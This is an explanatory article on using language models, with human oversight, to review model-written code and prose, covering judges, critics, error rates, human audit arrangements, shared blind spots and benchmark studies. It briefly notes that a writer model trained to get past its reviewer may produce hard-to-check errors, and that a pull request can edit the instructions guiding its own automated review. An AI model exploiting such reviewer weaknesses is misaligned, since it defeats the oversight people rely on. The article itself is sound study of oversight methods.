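# Automated review of text and code written by language models, under human oversight

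## What reviewing model output involves

Reviewing model output means checking finished text or code written by a language model for errors and deciding whether to accept it, return it or pass it on to someone else. Language models are programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that write prose or code on request. They now write more than people can read closely, so companies and researchers use other models for some or all of the checking. Much of the method is older than language models. Programmers have formally inspected each other's work since the 1970s, and publishers have long employed fact-checkers. The *writer* is the model or person that produced the output, and the *reviewer* is the model or person that examines it.

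### A code change

Programmers propose a change to shared code as a *pull request*, a set of edits to be reviewed before it is added. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. Someone records a bug or a wanted feature as an "issue". The writer edits a separate copy of the code, then opens the pull request with a title, a summary and a link to the issue. The reviewer sees the added and removed lines (the diff), the summary, the issue, and the results of any automatic tests the project runs. The reviewer comments on particular lines, with questions or proposed edits, and approves the change, rejects it or asks for a revision. If the reviewer asks for a revision, the writer amends the change and it is reviewed again. On GitHub, a widely used site for hosting code, a project's administrators can require approvals before any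 change is added.

In practice the reviewer often gets less than this. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study of 333,001 pull requests in which 34% had an empty description, and another study in which 34.3% had no link to an issue. These omissions make review harder, because reviewers need the reason for a change more than any other information and take it mainly from the description, according to research that *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) summarises. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) found that people usually gather context first, work out what a good change would look like, and then compare the code with that.

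An automated reviewer can work at the same point in the process. Copilot code review, GitHub's own model-based reviewer, usually leaves comments and ready-made edits in under 30 seconds. By default it only comments, and its review does not count towards the approvals a project requires. Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot give approvals that do count, in the repositories and file paths they pick, as GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is in public preview and is off by default.

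### A short factual report

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese test set of 1,913 claims taken from model answers. In one answer, a model asked whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan replies that a call normally costs money and that the number is 119. A program first splits each answer into claims that a reviewer can check one at a time, 11.3 per answer on average. The reviewer then sees a claim, the date on which it has to hold, and up to ten web pages from vetted sources, and returns a verdict of supported, refuted, or not enough information. The claim that a call costs money is refuted, since callers pay nothing. Annotators also recorded each claim's importance, because a mistake in the direct answer to a question, as in this case, matters more than a mistake in an aside.

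Of the claims that the annotators could settle either way, 21% were false. The questions came from misleading social media posts and the answers mostly from models of 2023 and 2024, so this figure is a poor guide to how often a current model is wrong on ordinary questions. The cost of human checking, about $7.50 per claim or roughly $85 for an average answer, is more informative. Unlike code, a report has no merge step, so its editor, or whoever asked for it, decides whether one refuted claim calls for correcting the report or rejecting it.

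### Judges, critics and reference answers

A model that reviews output usually works as an *LLM judge*, a language model asked to give a verdict or score. In the definition given in *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the judge receives the item, the criteria, the mode of comparison and sometimes a reference. It returns a result, which may come with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. The result can be a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two candidates (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*). Developers can also use these verdicts to train models, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

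The optional *reference answer*, an answer known to be right, makes a large difference because a judge that has one only needs to compare the output with it. Without one, the judge relies on what it already knows, and Li and colleagues note that it does poorly in fields where it lacks the relevant knowledge. Live review nearly always lacks a reference answer, since there is little need to ask a model for an answer someone already has.

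A *critic* is a language model that writes comments pointing out specific problems in an output. OpenAI built some of the early ones. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reported that a model's critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that critics caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that did not exist.

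### A thousand outputs

A reviewer can fail to report a real error (a *miss*) or report a problem that does not exist (a *false alarm*). *Recall* is the share of real errors that the reviewer reports. *Precision* is the share of its reports that identify real errors.

For example, a reviewer might check 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty, and catch 80% of the faults while wrongly flagging 10% of the sound outputs. That would give 80 correct flags and 90 false alarms (10% of 900), so precision would be 80/170, or 47%. Of the 830 outputs that weren't flagged, 20 (2.4%) would be faulty.

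If one output in ten is faulty, a reviewer that catches 80% of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones will raise more false flags than correct ones, because there are nine times as many sound outputs. If only 10 outputs in a thousand are faulty, the same reviewer will raise 8 correct flags and 99 false ones. Test results from balanced samples hide this effect. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two judges missed at most one of 46 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged three to five of 55 supported ones, but nearly half of that sample was faulty. If one claim in ten were faulty and a judge wrongly flagged supported claims at a rate of five in 55, about 45% of its flags would be wrong.

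The invented reviewer in the example above also performs better than the one tested in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026). In that study, a small model wrote solutions to short programming problems. Of 1,020 solutions that passed the tests the model could see, 110 failed a hidden set. An auditing model from a different company found 30% of those 110 over eight separate readings (with an uncertainty range of 20 to 41%), and flagged 16% of the sound solutions. At those rates, the reviewer in the example would miss 70 faults, and only 17% of its flags would be right. The visible tests had already removed the easy faults, leaving hard ones, so the figures do not describe review in general. Dong concludes that a recall figure means little without its false-alarm rate.

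### Three forms of human oversight

A person can approve every output, look only at the flagged ones, or audit a random sample. The table shows each arrangement applied to the thousand outputs, with the audit covering a random 100 of the 830 that passed.

| Form of oversight | Outputs the person reads | Missed faults the person could find (of 20) | False alarms the person could clear (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
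| Approves everything | 1,000 | 20 | 90 |
| Sees flagged cases only | 170 | 0 | 90 |
| Audits 100 passed outputs at random | 100 | 2.4 on average | 0 |

If a person has to approve everything, they will see all 20 missed faults, but they may miss them too. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study of the Mozilla project in which 54% of code reviews failed to identify bugs in approved changes. At that rate, a person who read all thousand items would still miss about 11 of the 20 faults.

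Passing flagged cases to a person, called *escalation*, takes much less work. CrossAudit, the system Dong tested, offers this as an option. If the model objects to a change and no automatic check supports the objection, the project can send the case to a person instead of blocking the change. That person can dismiss false alarms but never sees the 20 missed faults, however carefully they review the flagged cases.

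A random audit measures how many faults the reviewer misses, which nobody can do from the flagged items alone, and can expose a whole type of error that the reviewer never flags. It fixes very few faults directly, and the sample of 100 has about a 7% chance of containing none. It also works well alongside escalation, and the two together take 270 readings. The auditor should work without seeing the reviewer's verdict, as two law-trained annotators did in *GANDR* (2026), a study of a tool that checks legal claims against their citations. Measured against their labels for 148 claims, the tool had a precision of 0.802 and a recall of 0.875. The true recall may be lower, because the tool itself had split the text into claims and the annotators never saw anything it dropped at that step.

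### Three kinds of knowledge gap

Reviewers miss some errors through carelessness or weak reasoning. They miss others because of a *knowledge gap*, which means they lack a fact, a requirement or a piece of context they would need to recognize the error.

The missing information may be a fact about the world or about a specialist field. "Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee" is a well-formed, plausible sentence, and rereading it will not reveal that it is false. When Niwa and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 judge claims from memory, the models scored 0.55 and 0.60 on macro-F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, averages over the three verdicts, and has a maximum of 1. When given the passage that settled each claim, they scored 0.77 and 0.75, a large improvement that still left many wrong verdicts.

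A reviewer may also not know the project and what its owners want. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, gives an example from Phoenix, an open-source project. A coding agent, a model that edits code on its own, had changed some documentation, and a reviewer suggested giving more prominence to `async_evaluate_dataframe` as the more common pattern for batch work. The agent's text was not false, but the function was in a file that the pull request did not touch, and only someone who knew the project would have thought of it. Of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests, Farrag found that 6.5% name an existing item outside the change. This is probably an undercount, because the matching method misses many references.

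Teams can write some of this knowledge down. Copilot, for example, reads instruction files where a team can explain things like which odd-looking patterns are intentional. It reads them from the branch under review, so a pull request that edits the instructions also changes the guidance for its own review. GitHub presents this as a convenient way to test new instructions, but it seems like an awkward default for a reviewer that can approve pull requests.

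Omissions are the hardest problems to notice. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) took a pull request containing a short list of character replacements and deleted the line that began `'<' =>`. Every remaining line is correct, so only a reader who expects `<` to appear alongside `>` will see the problem. The best model of early 2025 scored 40% on such deletions in pull requests, even when given both the original and the edited version.

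More recent judges have the same weakness. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a note about it, and measured how often the judge scored a flawed note below the correct version. Across eight judge designs, this happened 79 to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered statement, and 50 to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing gives 50%. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar gap with draft answer keys, where two small models caught 71% and 86% of planted wrong entries but 10% and 15% of planted omissions. Fox and colleagues improved detection by having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of their two methods still missed most omissions, flagging 37% of the notes with an omission and 6% of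 the complete ones. Physicians may not find omissions harder to catch than other errors. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors of either kind, though on a different task.

### Checking code and checking prose

Code has a great advantage for reviewers because a computer can run it. A test gives the program an input and compares the result with the expected one, without relying on anyone's opinion. CrossAudit therefore distinguishes *verified* findings, which come from a program that can reproduce them, from *raised* findings, which are based on a model's reading.

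Tests are a limited check because they cover only what someone thought to specify. The first three model families in Dong's study failed to flag 57 faulty solutions, and in 44 of these the written task did not determine the behaviour that the hidden test checked. Two models made that classification afterwards, and no person checked it. Much of code review also concerns qualities that tests cannot assess, such as whether a variable has a clear name. Kamalı and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,400 changes that reviewers had prompted, of which 75% concerned how easy the code is to maintain and 25% what it does.

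A program can also check some prose. Dong built reports whose numbers a program could trace to a results file and a log. The program flagged all 49 cases in which the report, results file and log disagreed. It flagged none of the 25 in which all three had the same wrong number, because tracing a number shows only that the documents agree. The model auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the result from the accompanying code. In one case it got 1 where the report had 1,000.

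Most prose comes with no code to work from, so the reviewer has to find a source and then decide how strictly to read the claim against it. Experts differ on how strict to be. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, gives the example of a claim that "most states" openly question the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure. Experts may agree on all the evidence and still disagree on whether it supports "most", and the study traces most of their differences to how strictly they read claims. Whether a flag is correct or a false alarm therefore depends partly on the reviewer's standard. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator had accepted as supported, which the study attributes to the model's stricter standard for overstatement. These flags are false alarms by the annotator's standard, but an editor who dislikes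 overstatement might consider several of them correct.

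## Theory: what a reviewer can detect without knowing the answer

A reviewer with no reference answer, no sources and nothing to run can rely only on its own knowledge. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a small mathematical model of this situation, in which judging a proposed answer amounts to solving the problem again.

### The re-solving model

A question has *k* possible answers, one of them right. The judge works out its own answer, which is right with probability *c*, and accepts the proposed answer if the two match. Chen and colleagues call *c* the judge's competence. They also assume that the judge reaches its answer independently of the proposed one, and that a mistaken judge is equally likely to choose any of the *k* − 1 wrong answers.

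The judge accepts a right answer only when its own answer is also right, which happens with probability *c*. To accept a wrong answer, it must make the same mistake. It is wrong with probability 1 − *c* and then picks that particular wrong answer with probability 1/(*k* − 1), so it accepts a wrong answer with probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1).

The table applies this to questions with four options. Its last two columns assume a thousand answers, of which 100 are wrong.

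| Competence *c* | Accepts a right answer | Accepts a given wrong answer | Wrong answers rejected (of 100) | Right answers rejected (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 97 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 80 | 540 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 75 | 675 |

A judge with *c* = 0.4 catches 80% of the wrong answers, but only 13% of its rejections are correct. At *c* = 0.25, the judge is no more accurate than guessing, and 10% of its rejections are correct, the same rate as rejecting answers at random.

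With free-text answers, *k* is practically unlimited, so two independent mistakes almost never match and the judge accepts almost no wrong answers. It still rejects right answers with probability 1 − *c*. A real judge with no firm answer might instead accept a plausible one, and its ignorance would then cause it to miss errors.

Independence is the weakest assumption, because models trained on similar text tend to give the same wrong answers. Chen and colleagues allow for this by replacing (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1) with a "collusion rate", the probability that the judge's answer matches a wrong proposed answer. The judge then beats chance only if *c* is higher than the collusion rate. With four options and *c* = 0.4, a judge that repeats the writer's mistake 40% of the time accepts right and wrong answers equally often, even though it solves more questions than the 25% a guesser would. Using free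 text doesn't protect against a common misconception either, because a judge that also answers that Japan charges for ambulances will match the writer's error exactly.

### How well the model fits real judges

Chen and colleagues tested this on a program that repeatedly rewrites an AI agent's instructions and keeps the versions that score better. Claude Haiku wrote the answers, and Claude Sonnet scored them without affecting the run. They measured the probability that Sonnet scored a right answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. To estimate *c*, they had Sonnet answer the questions itself.

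A judge that never reads the answer will still score above 0.5 on this measure if it can tell how hard the question is, because right answers come mostly from easy questions. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes this effect. On factual questions, doing so lowered Sonnet's score from 0.855 to 0.735.

Sonnet solved 27% of five-option research mathematics questions by itself, where guessing gives 20%. Its score as a judge was 0.489, so it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. It solved 57% of factual questions, and its judging score, corrected for difficulty, was 0.735, below the theoretical maximum of 0.783 for that competence. Haiku scored 0.794 as a judge on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which was above its theoretical maximum of 0.694. Chen and colleagues had only one answer per question there, so they could not correct for difficulty.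 They also suggest that seeing a worked answer makes a weaker judge more competent than it is alone.

Four judges from other developers showed the same broad pattern. In mathematics they solved 8 to 21% of the questions and scored 0.31 to 0.57 as judges, and on factual questions they solved 33 to 80% and scored 0.67 to 0.80. However, four of these twelve combinations of judge and task scored above the maximum that the formula gives for the published figures, though none of the twelve scores had been corrected for difficulty. The evidence supports the rough claim that a judge which can't solve a kind of problem can't grade it unaided, but not the use of the formula to predict a particular judge's score.

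Chen and colleagues then let judges decide which new instructions to keep. On factual questions, the judge that had passed the earlier test accepted no harmful changes but had a false-rejection rate of 44%. In mathematics, a judge that had failed the test had a false-acceptance rate of 50%. The agent's final score there was 0.238, below the 0.350 it reached when the program accepted changes at random. They ran each arrangement only two or three times.

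Anyone using this as a screening test should be careful about where *c* comes from. Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 84% on the questions it finished, and 63% when the questions where it reached the length limit without answering were included. Its accuracy was 55% on a newer set of similar questions, which were less likely to have been in its training data.

### Is checking easier than producing?

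The re-solving model covers only questions with a single right answer, judged without a rubric or outside evidence. Chen and colleagues say it underestimates what a judge can detect in other cases. A judge can notice that the units are wrong, try a boundary case, or check one step of a supplied proof without being able to write the proof. A test suite or a trusted source helps even more, because it supplies a standard that does not depend on the judge's own solution.

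Many people make the broader claim that checking work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, made it in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, using the example of a large body of code with subtle bugs. People are bad at finding such bugs, but if a model points to one, it is much easier for them to decide whether it is real. Debate between models relies on the same idea.

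*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on the AI researcher Jason Wei's website, compares how long tasks take to do with how long they take to check. A Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it yourself. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. The essay also points out that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests, can make checking faster, but then somebody has already done much of the reviewing.

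*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a simple argument that checking is never much harder than solving when a question has exactly one right answer. Anyone who can solve the problem can check an answer by solving it and comparing, whereas someone who can only check might have to try candidates one by one until one passes. The paper also shows that this argument fails when a question has many right answers, because the checker's own answer and the proposed one can differ while both are right. Producing a right answer also gets easier as right answers become more common, since any of them will do, but the checker still has to decide borderline cases.

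A writer can know that its work is correct when a reviewer can't easily confirm it. Someone who multiplies two large primes knows that the product has exactly two prime factors, but a person given only the product has to factor it to confirm that. Most prose and code can be written in many acceptable ways, so a writer can keep to constructions it understands, while the reviewer has to check whatever it receives. The reviewer can send back anything too hard to check and ask for a simpler version or a supporting argument. This works well on tangled code, but not on errors that look easy to check and aren't, and a writer trained to get past the reviewer may produce more of those errors.

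Leike's example also covers only the decision to return a change, for which one confirmed bug is enough. A reviewer must also decide when to approve a change, which means believing that it has no serious bugs for any input the code might receive.

Models can learn to check answers without learning to produce them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) studies models whose output probabilities also serve as scores for ranking responses. It proves that such a model can learn to score right responses above wrong ones while its chance of producing a right response grows by no more than a constant factor, so a chance that starts near zero can stay there. In the paper's experiment, small models learned to check Hamiltonian cycles without learning to generate them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding one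 can take a very long search, but checking one only requires following the route.

The evidence from harder mathematics is encouraging but weaker than it looks. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded the steps of their own solutions to frontier mathematics problems. The share of their verdicts that matched the human annotators' was consistently higher than the share of steps they had got right. But a model that approved every step would match the annotators on exactly the steps it got right, so the result mainly shows that these models graded better than they would have by approving everything.

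Checking a fact differs from checking a proof because there are often no steps to work through. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models write 128 answers to each question, kept the answers that the same model rated best, and measured how much accuracy improved. In mathematics, this removed a larger share of the errors for models trained with more computing power. In information retrieval, most models gained nothing. These were base models from 2023 and 2024, which had not been further trained to act as assistants.

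In newer experiments, models were better at checking facts than at recalling them, though not for every kind of fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could supply it, and later training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition. A reviewer can therefore recognize somewhat more than it could answer unaided, which fits the suggestion about Haiku above. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on share prices and basketball scores. But neither ability appeared for the most thinly covered facts, and models could not reliably do both for winning lottery numbers, even recent ones.

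Davidson and colleagues also replaced some of the invented facts with new versions. When asked, the models gave the new answer, but they accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Real updates usually work this way, since a page announcing a new rule rarely lists every older statement it makes false. A reviewer with the same problem could state the current rule correctly and still approve a document that gives last year's.

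### Shared blind spots

Adding reviewers can reduce the number of missed errors. If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors, and their misses are independent, all three will miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of errors.

Suppose 10% of errors are invisible to all three reviewers, perhaps because spotting them requires a fact that none of the models has. Each reviewer still misses 20% of errors overall, so it must miss one in nine of the visible errors (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2). Even if the reviewers miss visible errors independently, all three miss 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10.1%, of all errors. Tested one at a time, these reviewers perform the same as the first three, but together they miss over twelve times as many errors.

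| Reviewers | Errors all miss, independent misses | Errors all miss, 10% invisible to everyone | Sound outputs flagged by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 27% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 10.0% | 65% |

The last column assumes that each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs, independently of the others. With a shared blind spot, the second reviewer removes nearly half of the misses, but the third lowers the miss rate by only one more percentage point. Every extra reviewer adds false alarms, and the miss rate never falls below 10% however many are added. Requiring two reviewers to agree before raising a flag would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

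The 10% figure is hypothetical, but models' errors do overlap heavily. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much as 3.5 independent ones.

Unanimous approval can't reveal a blind spot that all the reviewers share, because they all approve the errors in it. Catching those errors takes information the other reviewers lack. It could come from a model with access to the project's documents, a test that runs the code, or a person who knows what the customer asked for. A second model from another company helps only to the extent that its blind spots differ from the first model's. For most of the faults that three model families all missed in Dong's study, a fourth model would have worked from the same incomplete task description.

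### Measuring accuracy with fewer human labels

Developers use judges to find errors in individual outputs and also to measure how often a model is right overall. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, ICLR 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, its verdicts can cut the number of human labels needed for this measurement by at most half.

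Some human labels are necessary because a judge's errors carry over into its pass rate. Dorner and colleagues replaced the answer key of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of the questions right. This put the ten best models of mid-2024 in a very different order. With yes-or-no questions, the ranking can even be exactly reversed. This happens if the evaluated models all get right everything that the judge gets right, and more, because each extra right answer is then marked wrong.

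Debiasing corrects for this with a small labelled sample. Suppose a judge passes 85% of 10,000 outputs. A person labels another 200 chosen at random and finds 80% right, while the judge passes 86% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is six points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 79%. In general, the estimate is the judge's average score on the large set, plus the average human score minus the average judge score on the labelled set.

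This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning right on average, but it still varies with which 200 outputs the person happened to label. Scoring another million outputs with the judge would barely reduce that variation. The judge reduces the number of human labels needed only if the difference between its verdicts and the human ones varies little. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts correlate weakly with the human ones, so with the best weight, even a useless judge does not make the estimate worse.

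Dorner and colleagues calculate how many human labels this can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, *n* human labels give an estimate no more precise than *n*/(1 − ρ²) human labels would give alone. They prove this for any unbiased method that uses only the verdicts and labels, using the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimate. They also show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, the maximum is 2*n*.

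The second step of the proof writes ρ² in terms of the model's accuracy, the judge's agreement with the truth, and the share of the model's failures that the judge catches, then maximizes it. An example shows why this maximum is so low. Suppose the model gets 900 of 1,000 outputs right and the judge is equally accurate, so it makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 failures and its mistakes are all false alarms, so half of its 200 flags are wrong. Here ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is as useful as 1.8 labels would be without the judge. This factor approaches 2 as both accuracies approach 100%.

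The limit is much lower when the judge shares the model's blind spots. If, on a yes-or-no question, a less accurate judge makes all of the model's mistakes and some of its own, it never catches the model's failures, and the factor is at most 1.125.

The limit applies to estimating a model's accuracy, not to catching individual errors. The judge in the example reduces the labels needed for an accuracy estimate by less than half, but it would be excellent at review. A person could read the 200 outputs it flags, find all 100 faults and skip the other 800 outputs. A debiased estimate doesn't help a reviewer find errors, because it only gives the share of outputs that are right, such as 79%, without identifying the wrong ones.

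Actual savings are usually smaller than the theorem allows. Dorner and colleagues tried GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges on MMLU, and also GPT-4 on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. The factor stayed below two, often well below, except when the stronger judges evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In earlier studies they cite, the gain was rarely more than 50%. These models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used.

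Dorner and colleagues also prove a general version of the limit, which rises as the judge makes fewer mistakes relative to the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of four, and one that makes a tenth as many could reduce it by up to a factor of twenty. The limit is therefore much higher where tests or sources make judging much easier than the task itself.

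The theorem covers only unbiased estimates, so another way around it is to accept a little bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate together with the judge's recall and false-alarm rate. It uses the human labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's two rates and keeps the estimates of those rates within their ranges. This avoids extreme estimates when there are few labels. But if a range is wrong, the resulting bias can remain no matter how many outputs the judge scores.

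In tests, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of earlier methods, and a version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence cut it by up to about 30%. Since this error normally shrinks in proportion to the number of labels, these reductions are equivalent to adding roughly 10% and 43% more labels. This is useful but far from enough to replace human labellers. The main tests also used larger models to judge smaller ones, which is easier than evaluating a frontier model.

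When failures are rare, it is more important to estimate the false-alarm rate accurately than the recall. At a 5% failure rate, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate distorts the result 19 times as much as an equal error in the assumed recall, because there are 19 sound outputs for every failure.

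## Benchmark tests of reviewers with knowledge gaps

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, so researchers can test the effect of knowledge gaps directly by choosing whether to show the reviewer the answers. If reviewers judge an answer mostly by solving the problem again themselves, a reviewer that doesn't see the known answer should do well only on questions it could have answered itself.

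### Finance questions

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this on 160 questions about business and finance. Financial professionals wrote the questions and reference answers, spending about an hour on each pair. One question is about how a two-year telephone lease costing $21,000 in total affects a company's accounts after nine months. The right answer is an expense of $7,875, because an exception in the accounting standard IFRS 16 lets companies spread the cost of leasing low-value items evenly over the lease. A reviewer that didn't know about this exception might reject the right answer even if it made no arithmetic mistakes.

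The team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. Three annotators marked each answer and counted it as wrong if any part was wrong. Five of the models then judged the same answers. The team left out of the analysis the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement between judges and experts with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance agreement. If *a* is the share of answers on which they agree and *e* is the share expected by chance, kappa is (*a* − *e*)/(1 − *e*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. If the experts mark 80% of answers wrong, a judge that rejects every answer agrees with them 80% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

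| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | Kappa, no reference | Kappa, own answer as reference | Kappa, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

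Without a reference, these judges did much worse on questions they had answered wrongly themselves. A human reference raised GPT-4o's kappa on the same questions from 0.16 to 0.81, so most of the gap can't be explained by such questions being harder to grade. Each value is uncertain by about 0.14 either way, which is small compared with the difference between them.

A good reference can also make up for a weaker judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, answered only 46% of the finance questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 68%. But with human references, Qwen agreed with the experts more closely than GPT-4o did without any.

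A model can write the reference, as long as the reference is right. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers after experts had confirmed them. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a human reference edited to be wrong. An expert may therefore only need to check a model's draft answer key, but that check is essential. Krumdick and colleagues examined the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15.

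### Questions about a whole literature

The finance judges all date from 2024, and a newer model would presumably have answered more of the questions. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested Claude Opus 5.5, a frontier model from Anthropic, on questions that no model is likely to answer from memory. The questions are about perovskites, a class of materials used in experimental solar cells, and typically ask for the median of a measurement across many papers or how many papers meet a condition. A program computed the right answers to all 755 questions from 45,441 records of individual devices.

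Qwen3-14B, a small open model, answered each question in six setups, ranging from memory alone to searching papers and querying the database. Of its 4,530 answers, 20.4% were right. The judges then graded the answers with access to the computed answer, to the material the model had retrieved, or to only the question and the model's answer.

| Judge | What it received | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Kappa |
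|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Computed answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer only | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | Computed answer | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-14B | Question and answer only | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.09 |

With the computed answer, Opus made almost no mistakes. Without it, Opus still rejected most wrong answers, but 38% of the answers it accepted were wrong, because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about four to one. For Qwen3-14B the figure was 75%, barely better than the 80% expected from accepting answers at random.

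The retrieved passages made almost no difference to Opus because they rarely contained enough information to settle the question. It received at most eight passages, about 2,400 words, which is too little to check a median across hundreds of papers. Without the computed answer, Opus did little better than chance on comparisons between materials and on trends over time, with a kappa of at most 0.09. When given the answer, it reached about 0.9 on both.

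Even on questions about a single paper, Opus accepted 35.0% of the wrong answers without passages and 30.0% with them. A solar-cell paper often reports many devices, including the best one, untreated controls and secondary designs. An efficiency of 16.5% may therefore appear in the passage but belong to the wrong device, and the excerpt may not show which device it describes. The passages more than doubled the two small judges' kappas, but both judges still did much worse than Opus did without passages.

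Wrong answers based on database queries fooled Opus most often. Without further information, it accepted 46.6% of them, perhaps because an exact figure from a database looks authoritative. When Opus also saw the queries and their results, this fell to 26.0%. It could then notice that a query had computed a mean instead of a median, or had counted tin–lead cells as lead-free. With the computed answer, it accepted 0.8%. Opus didn't have access to the database in any of the three conditions, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would do if it could write its own queries.

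The study also shows that a judge's overall pass rate can be accurate even when many of its verdicts are wrong. With the retrieved material, Opus passed 20.8% of all answers, and 20.4% were actually correct. But it rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted a similar number of wrong ones, so the errors cancelled out in the total.

### References that contradict the judge

A reference is useful only if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told judges to grade against whatever reference they received. In one case, the new reference and the answer both named the racing driver Lando Norris, but the judge still marked the answer incorrect.

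Each judge marked equal numbers of answers that did and didn't match the reference, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On science questions, random replacements of the same type (a person for a person, for example) cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%. Llama 3.3 70B fell to 36.2%, worse than guessing. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four question sets, although the paper describes the losses as substantial for all judges. Training to reason at length before answering may partly explain GPT-5's smaller losses. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on the science questions, while the version that reasons at length lost 13.8.

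These failures seem to come from the judge's existing beliefs. When the replacement matched what the judge already believed, the loss almost disappeared. Judges were less likely to follow references that named famous people than those that named obscure ones, and more likely to follow references about facts that change often. The latter result is reassuring for facts such as today's share price. A long-standing rule that has just changed may be harder, because the judge will have seen the old version many times.

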